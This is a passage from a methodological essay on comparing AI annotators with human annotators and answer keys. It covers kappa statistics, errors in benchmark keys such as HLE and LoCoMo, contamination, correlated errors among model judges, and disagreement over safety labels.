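A model's 95% agreement with an answer key is not directly comparable to a kappa of 0.6 between two lawyers or doctors, though it can look far better. The figures use different statistics, only the kappa involves a second person's judgement, and they usually come from very different items. The table gives these details for some of the studies described so far.

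| Study | Annotators compared | Blindness | Filtering | Labels | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roitblat and colleagues (law) | Two teams of reviewers | Original labels hidden | None; random sample | 24% and 29% responsive | 70.3%; kappa 0.24 |
| Owens and colleagues (law) | Two doctoral researchers | Worked separately | Sample of 89 replies | Ten types | Kappa 0.66 |
| *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (medicine) | Two clinicians | System's name hidden | Only answers that had changed | 17% and 33% harmful | Kappa 0.39 |
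| Philipp and colleagues (medicine) | Pairs of physicians | Reference answer in view | Abstentions left out | Correct or incorrect | Kappa 0.61 |
| Serdar and Mertayak (benchmark) | Majority of three models, and the key | Key-blind | All 106 scenarios | Proceed or hold | 97.2% |
| Panda (benchmark) | Two people | Key-blind | None after the pipeline's own checks | 37% contradicting | 79.5%; kappa 0.565 |
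| Panda (benchmark) | Two people | Key-blind | 39 items dropped after discussion | 24% contradicting | Kappa 0.851 |
| Panda (benchmark) | Majority of three models, and the key | Key-blind | None after the pipeline's own checks | 37% contradicting | 79% |

Part of the apparent gap comes from the choice of statistic. If half of a key's labels are "unsafe", a model that matches 95% of the key has a kappa of 0.90, and two lawyers with a kappa of 0.6 agree on 80% of items. But if only 5% of the key's labels are "unsafe", and the model and both lawyers also use that label 5% of the time, a 95% match gives a kappa of only 0.47. Two lawyers with a kappa of 0.6 would then agree on 96% of items, so both their kappa and their percentage agreement would be higher than the model's.

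The number of grade categories also affects measured agreement. In *A-TMA* (2026), a study of memory in AI agents, a person regraded 100 answers that Llama 3.3 70B had graded, seeing the reference answer but not the model's grade. With three grades (correct, partially correct and incorrect), the person and the model agreed on 80% of answers, for a kappa of 0.70. Merging correct and partially correct into one grade raised agreement to 93% and kappa to 0.85.

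### Matching a key and matching a person

When two people label the same items, the mistakes of both lower their agreement. When one annotator is compared with a correct key, only that annotator's mistakes count. Suppose two people are equally accurate, make their errors independently, and choose between two equally common labels. If each is right on a share a of items, the kappa between them is:

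κ = (2a − 1)²

If their mistakes are independent, two lawyers with 80% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.6 would each match a perfect key on about 89% of items. A model that matches the key on 95% of items is then about 6 points more accurate than either lawyer, although its score is 15 points above their raw agreement. If the lawyers share some mistakes, they are less accurate and the model's lead is larger.

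Many answer keys record the label that an item's author wrote the text to fit. The email about shredding documents, by contrast, was not written to be responsive to a lawsuit. A model that matches an intended label has labelled the item as its author meant it to be labelled, but another careful reader might have labelled it differently.

A model can also pick up the intended label from the way an item is written. Panda gave three models the draft messages in TWIST without the conversation that the drafts were supposed to contradict or fit. GPT-4o still flagged 71% of the contradicting drafts, but only 10% to 15% of the others. Claude flagged 34% of the contradicting drafts and Gemini 3%. GPT-4o had written the drafts, and its contradicting ones seem to have a recognisable style, so part of GPT-4o's agreement with the answer key could come from the wording alone.

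Items written for a benchmark are usually clearer than cases from practice because benchmark builders ask for clarity. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and colleagues (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, describe Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions. Contributors had to submit precise, unambiguous questions with short answers, and the organisers banned open-ended ones. By contrast, a lawyer reviewing a company's files has to label whatever its employees wrote. Clarity also varies between benchmarks. In the *A-TMA* check, agreement between the same person and model had a kappa of 0.82 on one dataset and 0.58 on LoCoMo, the memory benchmark, where they often disagreed about relative dates and about answers that left out a detail.

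### Filtered and enriched samples

Removing disputed items makes any annotator look better, as when TWIST's kappa rose from 0.565 to 0.851. *UrduMMLU* (2026) had two people answer each of thousands of exam questions that came without a key, and kept a question only if both chose the same valid answer and neither raised a problem. Of the 16,070 questions that both people answered without reservations, they agreed on 14,459, or 90%. On the questions that were kept, their agreement is necessarily 100%. A model scored against that key answers only questions on which people agreed, so its score should be compared with the 100%. Comparing it with the 90% would overstate the model's performance relative to people's.

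HLE filtered in the opposite direction, rejecting questions that leading models answered correctly. This makes the benchmark harder, but it also raises the share of questions with a wrong answer in the key. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with a wrong key, and models can correctly answer 80% of the questions. The filter removes 760 of the 950 questions with a correct key and leaves 190. It keeps nearly all of the 50 with a wrong key, because a model that answers one of those correctly appears to have failed. The share of wrong keys rises from 5% to 21%, and human reviewers then have to find them.

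Researchers also enrich samples, adding extra cases of a rare label so that they can measure agreement on it. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether writing a story about one's own life under a policy change affects attitudes to that policy. They used GPT-4.1-mini to mark comments in which participants showed that they had already made up their minds, and about 10% did. To check these labels, two people independently coded 200 comments without seeing the model's labels.

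Half of the 200 comments were a random sample. The other, enriched half included 55 comments the model had flagged under an earlier version of the prompt. The table's figures for the enriched half follow from the published counts.

| Pair | Kappa, all 200 | Kappa, enriched half | Kappa, random half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A and person B | 0.83 (15 disagreements) | 0.78 (11) | 0.80 (4) |
| Model and person A | 0.91 (8) | 0.94 (3) | 0.71 (5) |
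| Model and person B | 0.80 (17) | 0.80 (10) | 0.66 (7) |

On the enriched half, the model agreed with each person slightly better than they agreed with each other, but on the random half it agreed less well with both. The random half resembles the rest of the comments, but it contains only 9 to 13 positive labels from each annotator, and the 95% interval for the kappa between the model and person A runs from 0.39 to 0.93. Changing one or two labels would move these kappas a lot.

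Raw agreement hardly changed between the full set and the random half, so the lower kappas mostly reflect how rare the label is. But Ashkinaze and colleagues point out that choosing comments by a model's label can inflate agreement with that model, which probably explains why enrichment improved the model's results but not the human coders'. A benchmark builder who wants more examples of a rare label could find them with a keyword search or a different model, and should still report the random half separately.

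Blinding can fail even when a study's design calls for it. For *SpecRead* (2026), a test of whether models understand hardware specifications, two language models re-marked 93 answers that automatic scoring could not settle. On two batches, the second model accidentally received the first one's notes. The two models agreed on 31 of the 33 answers in those batches (94%) and on 52 of the other 60 (87%). The difference could be chance, and removing the affected batches lowers kappa only from 0.77 to 0.72. The second model reported that it had disregarded the notes, but this is weak evidence because neither people nor models can reliably tell what influenced them.

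### Answers that the model may have seen

The second lawyer to label a document has normally not seen the first lawyer's label. A model, however, may have seen a public benchmark's answer key during training, and its agreement with the key could then be partly recall. HLE's organisers therefore list models released after the benchmark separately, since the developers of those models had access to the questions. They also keep a private set of questions for comparison.

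It is difficult to tell whether a model has seen a particular answer key. For *BenchMarker* (2026), annotators searched for test questions on four search engines and recorded any exact copy on a web page. A copy shows that the question was available, but not that a developer trained on it, and this method misses paraphrases.

Scores by year are also weak evidence of whether models saw the exams in training. Santos, Bonás and colleagues (2026) tested models on Brazilian university entrance exams from 2022 to 2025 in *BLUEX v2*. They found no jump in scores on the two older years, but they do not rule out exposure. Many of the models are recent enough to have been trained on all four years of exams, which would also produce similar scores across years.

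Unpublished questions are the best protection, but even they can leak. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues published 50 new research problems in theoretical physics in *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026). To their knowledge, no answer was public when they tested the models. But some of the experts who contributed problems had used AI tools to help solve them, so the researchers could not rule out a leak.

### The ceiling that errors in a key create

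If part of a key is wrong, an annotator who makes no mistakes cannot match all of it. Let e be the share of the key that is wrong, s the share of the correctly keyed items that the annotator gets wrong, and r the share of the key's errors that the annotator repeats. The match with the key is:

match = (1 − e)(1 − s) + e × r

Suppose that 5% of the labels in a two-label answer key are wrong. A perfect annotator matches the key on 95% of items. An annotator that matches it on 98% must repeat at least three fifths of the key's errors, because the correct labels account for at most 95 percentage points. That annotator is right on at most 97% of items, yet it scores higher than the perfect one. A very high match with a flawed key is therefore evidence of shared errors, which could come from training on the key or from misreading items the same way the key's author did.

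In Serdar and Mertayak's benchmark, the majority label from three human raters differed from the key on 13 of the 106 scenarios, while the models that had not seen the key differed on only three. If the people were right about all 13, the models repeated at least ten of the key's errors. If the key was right, the models were more accurate than the people. The percentages alone are compatible with both.

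Audits show that error rates of around 5% are common in widely used benchmarks. Penfield Labs' *We audited LoCoMo* (2026) found errors in 6.4% of LoCoMo's answers, so a system that answered every question correctly would score only about 93.6%. One answer identifies a car as a Ferrari 488 GTB, although the conversation mentions only "this beauty" and the caption describes a red sports car. In another, a speaker refers to "last Saturday" on a Thursday, but the key gives the date of the Sunday. Another 24 questions attribute a remark to the wrong person.

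*LazyMem* (2026) reports a similar rate from a separate check, in which 19 of 314 LoCoMo questions (6.1%) had wrong answers. The paper's main scores still include those questions. LoCoMo-Plus, an extension of LoCoMo, contains all 1,540 original questions unchanged. *DolphinBench* (2026) notes that users have also reported wrong answers in LongMemEval, a common alternative to LoCoMo.

A system can exceed LoCoMo's ceiling without repeating the answer key's errors if the judge is lenient. Penfield Labs found that the usual GPT-4o-mini judge rejected about 89% of answers with a wrong name or date, but accepted nearly two thirds of vague answers that had the right topic and none of the details. A score of 95% on LoCoMo could therefore reflect errors shared with the answer key or lenient grading.

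*Lie to Me* (2026) cites an error rate of roughly 6.7% for the general-knowledge test MMLU, which limits meaningful scores to about 93%. The errors are concentrated in virology, professional medicine and college mathematics, so the rate depends on which questions a study uses. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) compared 373 MMLU questions with an expert review, which had marked only nine (2.4%) as flawed.

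Some answer keys contain far more errors. FOLIO and MALLS test whether models can translate English sentences into formal logic. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) found errors in about 42% of the items it checked in each dataset, and models' accuracy rose by 11 to 23 points after correction.

Estimates of the error rate in HLE's answer key vary. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for research, concluded that about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers were wrong or misleading. HLE's own reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its answer fully. Scale AI later put the rate at 18% for a health-focused subset, or 25% if a single dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. The estimated error rate of a key therefore depends on a rule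 for settling disagreements, as does the key itself.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked all 2,500 HLE questions using outside experts, repeated attempts by several models, and a final decision by their own reviewers. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The revisions covered unclear questions and faulty notation as well as wrong answers, so 1,143 is not a count of wrong answers. The average accuracy of eight models rose by 7 to 10 points on the revised benchmark, and by 30 to 40 points on questions where the problem or answer had been wrong.

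An official key can be far more consistent. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) found that official Taiwanese exam keys agreed across years 99.91% of the time. It treats the remaining 0.09% as the minimum error in any score on those exams. The true error could be larger, because this measure misses wrong answers that an exam board repeats every year.

### When the model is right and the key is wrong

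Models are now good enough to find mistakes in experts' answers. When Chandra and colleagues first graded GPT-6 Astra's solutions to their physics problems, they marked several correct ones wrong because the experts who contributed those problems had made subtle mistakes in their own solutions. The experts found the mistakes when asked to look again. After the corrections, Astra's final score was 49 out of 50.

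The experts had good reason to accept these corrections, because anyone with the right training can redo a calculation. But if a model's label for whether a request is harmful differs from the key's, the key's author has no comparable way to check which is correct.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of six physics benchmarks by a team of faculty and graduate researchers. On the three benchmarks built from public exercises, the team examined 152 cases in which every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong. Only four were errors by the model, and the rest came from faulty questions, wrong reference answers or automatic graders that rejected correct answers. One grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had the same value written as √6P/18.

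The effect on scores was large, but the reasons differ between benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Questions before and after | GPT-5.6-Sol's score before and after |
|---|---|---|
| HLE, physics questions | 202, 116 | 47.3%, 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50, 49 | 61.0%, 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70, 54 | 32.3%, 87.5% |

The rise on HLE comes from dropping questions. The score went from 47.3% on 202 questions, or about 96 correct answers, to 78.7% on 116, or about 91. The higher score can be trusted only as far as the auditors' judgement that the dropped questions were defective. The result for CMT-Benchmark, a set of problems in condensed matter theory, is more convincing because the auditors kept all but one question and repaired 29. For CritPt, Ansari and colleagues had no access to the official answers and derived their own. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% against those answers before anyone changed a question,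 so most of the rise came from the new answers or the different grading.

Checking only the items on which a model disagrees with the key has a serious drawback because it misses the errors they share. If the annotator that matches 98% of a key with 5% errors makes no mistakes on the correctly keyed items, the 2% on which it differs from the key are all errors in the key. Experts who review those items will correct every one, and the annotator will then match 100% of the new key. But the other 3% of labels are still wrong, and the annotator is wrong about all of them. The audit has improved the key but left no disagreements to indicate that errors remain.

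To save time, several recent audits use models' answers to choose which questions people review. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reviewed exam questions on which at most one model matched the answer key, and found two wrong answers in the key to a published high-school statistics exam with 25 multiple-choice questions. *IslamicTurathBench* (2026) used models' answers to select 462 questions for expert review, and the experts corrected 112 of them, or 3.2% of the whole benchmark.

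*MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026) acknowledges that the error rate of the whole benchmark is still unknown, because its corrections come from questions that one system answered confidently but scored zero on. To estimate that rate, experts would need to check a random sample that includes items where the model and the key agree.

### People and models tested under the same conditions

The most useful comparisons measure agreement between people, and between people and a model, on the same items with the same instructions. Two recent studies did this, as did *The As-If Machine*. The table shows the random half of that paper's sample.

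| Study | Items | People with each other | Model with each person | Disagreements per 100 items: people; model with each person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santos and colleagues | 200 grading decisions | Kappa 0.82 | Kappa 0.69 and 0.64 | 5.5; 10.5 and 13 |
| Ashkinaze and colleagues | 100 comments | Kappa 0.80 | Kappa 0.71 and 0.66 | 4; 5 and 7 |

Santos and colleagues used Sabiá-4, a Brazilian model, to grade written exam answers. Sabiá-4 turned each official answer into a list of points that a response should contain, then decided whether each point was present. Two people made the same decisions using the same list, so neither side had extra information. Santos and colleagues describe the model's 89.5% agreement with the people as substantial and compare it with the 94.5% agreement between the two people. But the model disagreed with each person about twice as often as the two people disagreed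 with each other. In most of its errors, it gave credit that the people had withheld.

The 200 decisions concern answers to only 11 exam questions, so one badly worded point could account for several disagreements. Santos and colleagues had also refined the model's instructions by studying its disagreements with people. Even so, people did better than the model on a task with a fairly explicit standard.

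The other study, *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026), produced a different result on less clear material. It gave eight AI systems company documents with an ambiguous sign of danger, such as a rise in workplace accidents that the safety coordinator played down. Each system reviewed the documents with and without an instruction to maximise profit. A panel of Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all from 2025, classified each response as conservative, neutral or permissive. Two people also classified 100 of the responses.

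| Pair | Raw agreement | Kappa, three labels | Kappa, permissive or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two people | 76% | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Panel and first person | 76% | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Panel and second person | 90% | 0.82 | 0.81 |

A kappa of 0.55 is as good as the agreement between the people in this study, though it would have been a poor result on the Brazilian exams, where the people reached 0.82. The study therefore concludes that the panel agrees with each person at least as well as the people agree with each other. This is true for the two-label version that its main result uses and very nearly true for all three labels. The panel has an advantage, however, because a majority of three models is likely to be more consistent than one person.

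The study had only two human annotators, so it cannot explain why the panel agreed so much better with the second. The first may have applied an unusual standard, or the second may have made some of the same mistakes as the panel. One of the two had expertise in safety and compliance, but So does not say which. If it was the first, the panel agreed less with the specialist than with the other annotator. Having a few more specialists label the same 100 responses could show whether the first annotator's standard was unusual, although they could also share mistakes with the panel.

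## Whether annotators' errors are independent

Two annotators can agree because both are right or because both made the same mistake. Agreement rates include both cases, so anyone who treats agreement as evidence of accuracy is assuming that shared mistakes are rare. Blind double-coding requires this assumption as much as a panel of models does.

### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose two annotators choose between two labels, and each is right on a share p of items. If their errors are independent, a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

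agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

For 90% agreement, the equation gives each annotator an accuracy of either 94.7% or 5.3%. If the annotators do better than chance, their accuracy must be 94.7%.

Without independence, the same 90% agreement is much weaker evidence of accuracy. On the 10% of items where the annotators disagree, exactly one of them is right, which adds 5 points to their average accuracy. On the other 90%, they could both be always right or always wrong. Their average accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 5% to 95%, and assuming independence gives a figure close to the top of that range.

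Disagreement is better evidence, because when two annotators disagree about an item that has a single correct label, at least one of them is wrong. The two teams that re-reviewed the Verizon documents agreed on 70.3% of them. If each document had a single correct label, the teams' average accuracy was at most about 85%, whether or not their errors were independent.

A correlation coefficient, φ, can describe how far two annotators err on the same items. It is 0 when their errors are independent and 1 when they make all their errors together. For two equally accurate annotators, the formula becomes:

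agreement = 1 − 2p(1 − p)(1 − φ)

| Correlation between errors | Accuracy implied by 90% agreement |
|---|---|
| 0 | 94.7% |
| 0.2 | 93.3% |
| 0.4 | 90.8% |
| 0.6 | 85.4% |
| 0.8 | 50.0% |

Spencer (2006), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, applied the same reasoning to 290 American criminal trials in which judges had reported how they would have decided the case. Judge and jury agreed in 77% of the trials. If they were equally accurate and their errors were independent, the juries were right in 87% of the trials.

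Spencer treats 87% as an optimistic estimate of jury accuracy. Judge and jury hear the same evidence and may feel the same pressure from the community, and a case that is hard for one is probably hard for the other. If these common influences raised agreement by 6.5 percentage points, the estimate would fall to 82%. More detailed models, which also used ratings of the strength of the evidence, gave estimates of 83% to 85%. These models still do not account for strong evidence that misleads both judge and jury.

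Medical reviewers face a similar problem when they select studies. If two reviewers each miss 13% of relevant studies, and their errors are independent, both will miss only 1.7%. The published upper figure for pairs is 3%. A higher figure is what one would expect if some abstracts mislead both reviewers, but the comparison is rough because a pair can also decide to reject a study that one of them wanted to keep.

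### Estimating error rates without an answer key

Doctors often need to know how accurate their colleagues are when nobody knows the right answer. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a method for this while working on errors in patient records. One of their examples involved five anaesthetists who rated patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale. The method has four steps:

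1. Make a provisional guess at each item's correct label, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat those guesses as correct, and estimate how common each label is and what mistakes each annotator tends to make.
3. Use these estimates to recalculate the probability of each label for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the new probabilities in place of the guesses, until the figures stop changing.

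The result can overrule a majority. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example that translates easily to safety labels. Suppose 20% of requests are unsafe. Annotator A flags 75% of unsafe requests and 40% of safe ones, B flags 65% and 30%, and C flags 90% and 20%. If A and B flag a request and C does not, the two explanations have these relative weights:

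unsafe: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975

safe: 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768

The request has only an 11% chance of being unsafe, even though two of the three annotators, A and B, flagged it. A and B often flag safe requests, and C, which did not flag this one, rarely misses an unsafe request.

This method needs at least three annotators. *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) explains that two annotators choosing between two labels produce three independent pieces of information, but the method must estimate five unknowns, which are two error rates for each annotator and how common the condition is. A third annotator brings both totals to seven. Double-coding by two people therefore cannot reveal their error rates without further assumptions, however many items they label.

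Even with three annotators, the method assumes that errors are independent among items with the same correct label. Walter and Irwig applied it to three experienced readers who had checked the chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers for thickening of the lung lining. They estimated that the first and third readers missed 24% and 25% of true cases, while the second missed 36% and also raised more false alarms. The second reader may have been less accurate, but the data would look much the same if the other two had made some of the same errors, because their agreement would have made the second seem wrong.

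In an extreme case, two models mislabel exactly the same 20% of requests, and a person labels every request correctly. The method will then estimate that the models are always right and the person is wrong 20% of the time. These estimates fit the labels perfectly, so labelling more items would not expose the mistake. With four or more annotators, a researcher can test whether the independence assumption fits the data, but Walter and Irwig warn that the test may miss real dependence and can also fail for other reasons.

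### Nine models and about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested whether models from different companies make different mistakes. The study used nine models from seven families: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. In the main test, the models labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences from the MNLI dataset, deciding whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and their most common answer counted as correct.

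The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. Kohli converted this into a number of effective votes with a formula from survey statistics, where k is the number of models:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

The average of the nine votes is thus about as informative as the average of two independent votes. Five models provide the equivalent of 1.96 independent votes, and at this correlation no number of models could provide more than 2.6. If the five models on Young and Moody's panel shared errors to the same degree, their agreement on malicious code would be equivalent to agreement between about two independent models.

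The number of effective votes does not directly give the accuracy of a majority vote, so Kohli also simulated panels whose members had the same error rates but voted independently. The simulation accounted for some items being harder than others. The table also includes two more sets of 1,000 items, with 100 human labels per item, and 1,000 items from RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two responses.

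| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best single model's accuracy | Accuracy expected from independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel was barely more accurate than its best member on MNLI and less accurate elsewhere, although a benchmark builder without an answer key would not know which member was best. All nine models gave the same label to 319 of the MNLI pairs, and 90.9% of those labels were correct. If the models' errors had been independent, about 99.98% would have been correct. Accuracy was 63.1% on the other pairs, so disagreement helped to identify doubtful labels.

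Errors were only slightly less correlated between models from different companies (about 0.39) than between models from the same company (about 0.44). The three most correlated pairs all combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Rewording the prompt or reversing the order of the labels hardly changed the number of effective votes, and asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 1.94.

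More complex ways of combining votes didn't help much either. Dawid and Skene's method was 70.7% accurate on MNLI, slightly worse than a simple majority vote, but it did slightly better than a majority vote on AlphaNLI. Weighting the models by their known accuracy gained 0.2 points on MNLI.

Some of the models' shared errors may be defensible readings, because the most common answer in a crowd can be wrong or can be one of several reasonable answers. All nine models missed the key on 51 MNLI pairs, and 36 of these came from the third of the sample on which people disagreed most. On average, 35% of people had given the panel's answer. But ambiguity cannot explain the whole result. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes, and the lowest figure in the table was for RewardBench, which has a fixed answer key instead of a crowd majority.

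The comparison with people is less secure. Kohli reports 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes for human panels, about twice the figure for models, using ten labels drawn at random for each item from the pool of 100. The same people had set the answer key, so any mistake that most of them shared counted as correct, which favours the human panels. The random draws also represent strangers from a crowd, and two colleagues who learned the task together could share many more errors.

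### Choosing the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer. They studied 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. On the smaller leaderboard, the models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. On the larger one, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

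Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Two models from Google and Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, so using them as two independent annotators would in effect be using one.

These models are now old, but *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same pattern. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was 84.3% accurate, while the best single model reached 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so the vote often missed a correct answer that some model had given.

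Part of this pattern could come from errors in the answer keys. If a key is wrong, every model that knows the right answer will choose the same option and be marked wrong. Both leaderboards used questions from MMLU, and by one estimate about 6.5% of MMLU questions contain an error. If all of those errors were wrong answers in the key, a model that matches the key on 90% of questions could be right on up to about two thirds of the rest. This share grows as models improve, which may help explain why accurate models seem to make the same mistakes. Models can also easily agree more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, for people as well as models.

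Shared errors affect model judges in the same way whatever their cause. Kim and colleagues graded models using another model's answers as the key. They found that this overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than the judge, because a wrong answer counted as correct when the judge had given the same one. The effect was especially large for models from the same company as the judge.

### Separating a correct label from a shared bias

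Collecting more opinions may not correct a shared bias, because the new opinions may have the same bias. In *JABER*, Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026) propose a method that tracks both whether the current label is correct and whether something is pushing reviewers towards it. For example, model judges might prefer the longer of two answers regardless of its quality.

Suppose a label has a 70% chance of being correct, and there is a separate 20% chance that a bias favours it. Reviewers without the bias support a correct label 80% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Reviewers with the bias support a wrong label 80% of the time. If 80% of a long series of reviews support the label, a calculation that treats the reviews as independent will give a probability close to 100% that the label is correct.

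But two explanations predict exactly this level of support. Either the label is correct and the bias is absent, which has a prior probability of 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, or the label is wrong and the bias is present, which has a prior probability of 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. More reviews of the same kind cannot distinguish between them, so the probability that the label is correct levels off at 0.56 / 0.62, or about 90%. Raising it further requires a different kind of evidence, such as a check by someone who has not seen the misleading material.

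Yang and colleagues tested the method on 40 factual claims, giving some of the models a background note that could be misleading. One claim was that *The Hobbit* did not come out on 21 September 1937, though it did. The note gave the date as 22 September. A reviewing model and a relabelling model, both from Alibaba's Qwen series, followed the note and supported the wrong label. The method estimated a 76% chance that the label was correct and sent the claim to a DeepSeek model, which looked up the evidence without access to the note and restored the right label.

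JABER made no errors on the 40 claims, but a version that ignored shared bias made only one, and the best fixed order of checks did exactly as well as JABER. The method also needs estimates of how likely a bias is and how strongly it affects each kind of check, which a builder may not have. A separate analysis shows more clearly that repeated judgments can add almost no information. On deliberately misleading items from LLMBar, a test of model judges, later judgments supported the initial choice 68.8% of the time when it was right and 68.5% when it was wrong.

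### Whether people share errors too

Human annotators can make the same mistakes. Passonneau and Carpenter describe a project to mark names in text in which annotators tended to miss the same difficult names, so their agreement made them look more accurate than they were. Walter and Irwig expect clinicians with similar training to misclassify the same patients, though they offer no measurements. Liu and colleagues' blind specialist also rejected some interpretations that trained coders appeared to share.

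Whether annotators' errors are independent probably depends on what causes them. If a tired lawyer overlooks an email about shredding, a second lawyer would often catch it. A codebook that defines a category badly leads everyone who follows it to the same wrong label. Calibration meetings, where annotators discuss practice items until they apply the rules alike, may correct individual misunderstandings or spread the most confident person's misunderstanding to the whole team. Agreement would rise in both cases, so we cannot tell which happened from the increase in agreement that Nakamura, Tan and Yean saw after rewriting their codebook.

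Measuring this would require items whose correct labels do not depend on the annotators' judgment. Researchers could plant known errors, as Shawon and colleagues did in simulated patients' histories. They could then randomly assign people to receive a codebook with calibration meetings, the same codebook without meetings, or only a short definition. Several models would receive either the codebook or the definition, and every person and model would label every item blind.

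The researchers could then compare error correlations among people who trained together, among people who did not, among models, and between people and models. The last correlation matters most for a benchmark builder who checks model labels against a human sample, because the check can reveal only the model errors that people do not share.

Such a study would need many items. If two annotators are each wrong on 5% of 1,000 items, they will share two or three errors on average if their errors are independent, and about 21 if their errors correlate at 0.4. With 100 items, the expected numbers are 0.25 and 2, which are too close to tell apart reliably. Many validation studies of model annotators use about 100 items.

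## Whether a safety item has one correct label

An annotator can make an error only if the item has a correct label. A physics problem has one, but a safety item may not. Annotators can disagree about safety because someone made a mistake, because the rule is unclear, or because they hold different values, so a benchmark builder who treats every disagreement as a mistake will sometimes correct annotators who were not wrong.

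### Why annotators disagree

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how much paracetamol an adult can take in a day. The chatbot gives the limit printed on the packet, and annotators label its reply safe or unsafe.

One annotator sees a question about doses, suspects the user's motives and marks the reply unsafe, although the instructions are to judge only the reply. This is a mistake that a second look would probably correct.

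Two other annotators follow a rule that chatbots must not give medical advice. One thinks repeating the packet's instructions counts as advice, and the other calls it general information. The rule is ambiguous on this point, so the builder needs to rewrite it.

Another two annotators agree about what the reply says and what it could lead to, but disagree about how the chatbot should respond. One would have it send everyone to a pharmacist, to protect a few vulnerable users. The other thinks adults should get a straight answer to an ordinary question. Rereading the reply will not settle their disagreement, and a clearer rule would only record which view the benchmark's builder had chosen.

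For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten members of annotation teams. They add two more causes. An item may lack necessary information, for example if the user doesn't say whether the medicine is for a child. The annotator may also be the wrong kind, as when a model labels items for a study of people's preferences. Each cause needs its own remedy, such as retraining annotators who make mistakes or removing items that nobody could label. For differences in values, they suggest better instructions. These can make the labels more uniform, but someone still has to decide whose values the instructions should express.

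Asking people to label the same items again later can help identify mistakes, because someone who misread an item will often change the label, while someone with a settled view will repeat it. Harvey and colleagues suggest that repeat labelling can also separate unclear rules from differences in values. This seems doubtful, because a person who has settled on one reading of an unclear rule will also repeat their label. Few researchers use repeat labelling. Harvey and colleagues cite a search of more than 80,000 papers on language processing, of which only 56 reported how consistently annotators repeated their own labels.

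### Inferring the rule that each annotator applies

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, look for the causes of disagreement in the labels themselves. They infer the rule that each annotator seems to apply, partly because people and models often explain their own decisions inaccurately. The method has four steps:

1. GPT-4o reads a safety dataset and lists the words and phrases that bear on safety. Merging similar entries leaves 483 concepts, such as "ammunition".
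2. Another model marks which concepts appear in each text, about ten on average. The concepts describe what the text mentions, not whether it is harmful.
3. For each annotator, a simple statistical model learns which concepts, or combinations of them, predict the label "unsafe". It treats a text as safe unless something in it counts as evidence of harm.
4. The researchers compare the results. A combination that matters for one annotator but not for another suggests where the two differ.

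The first test of the method used five model annotators, all now old: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2-7B-Instruct. The models labelled chatbot responses from two safety datasets, WildGuardMix and the part of BeaverTails that covers drugs, weapons and banned substances. Any two models disagreed on 10% to 20% of the BeaverTails responses.

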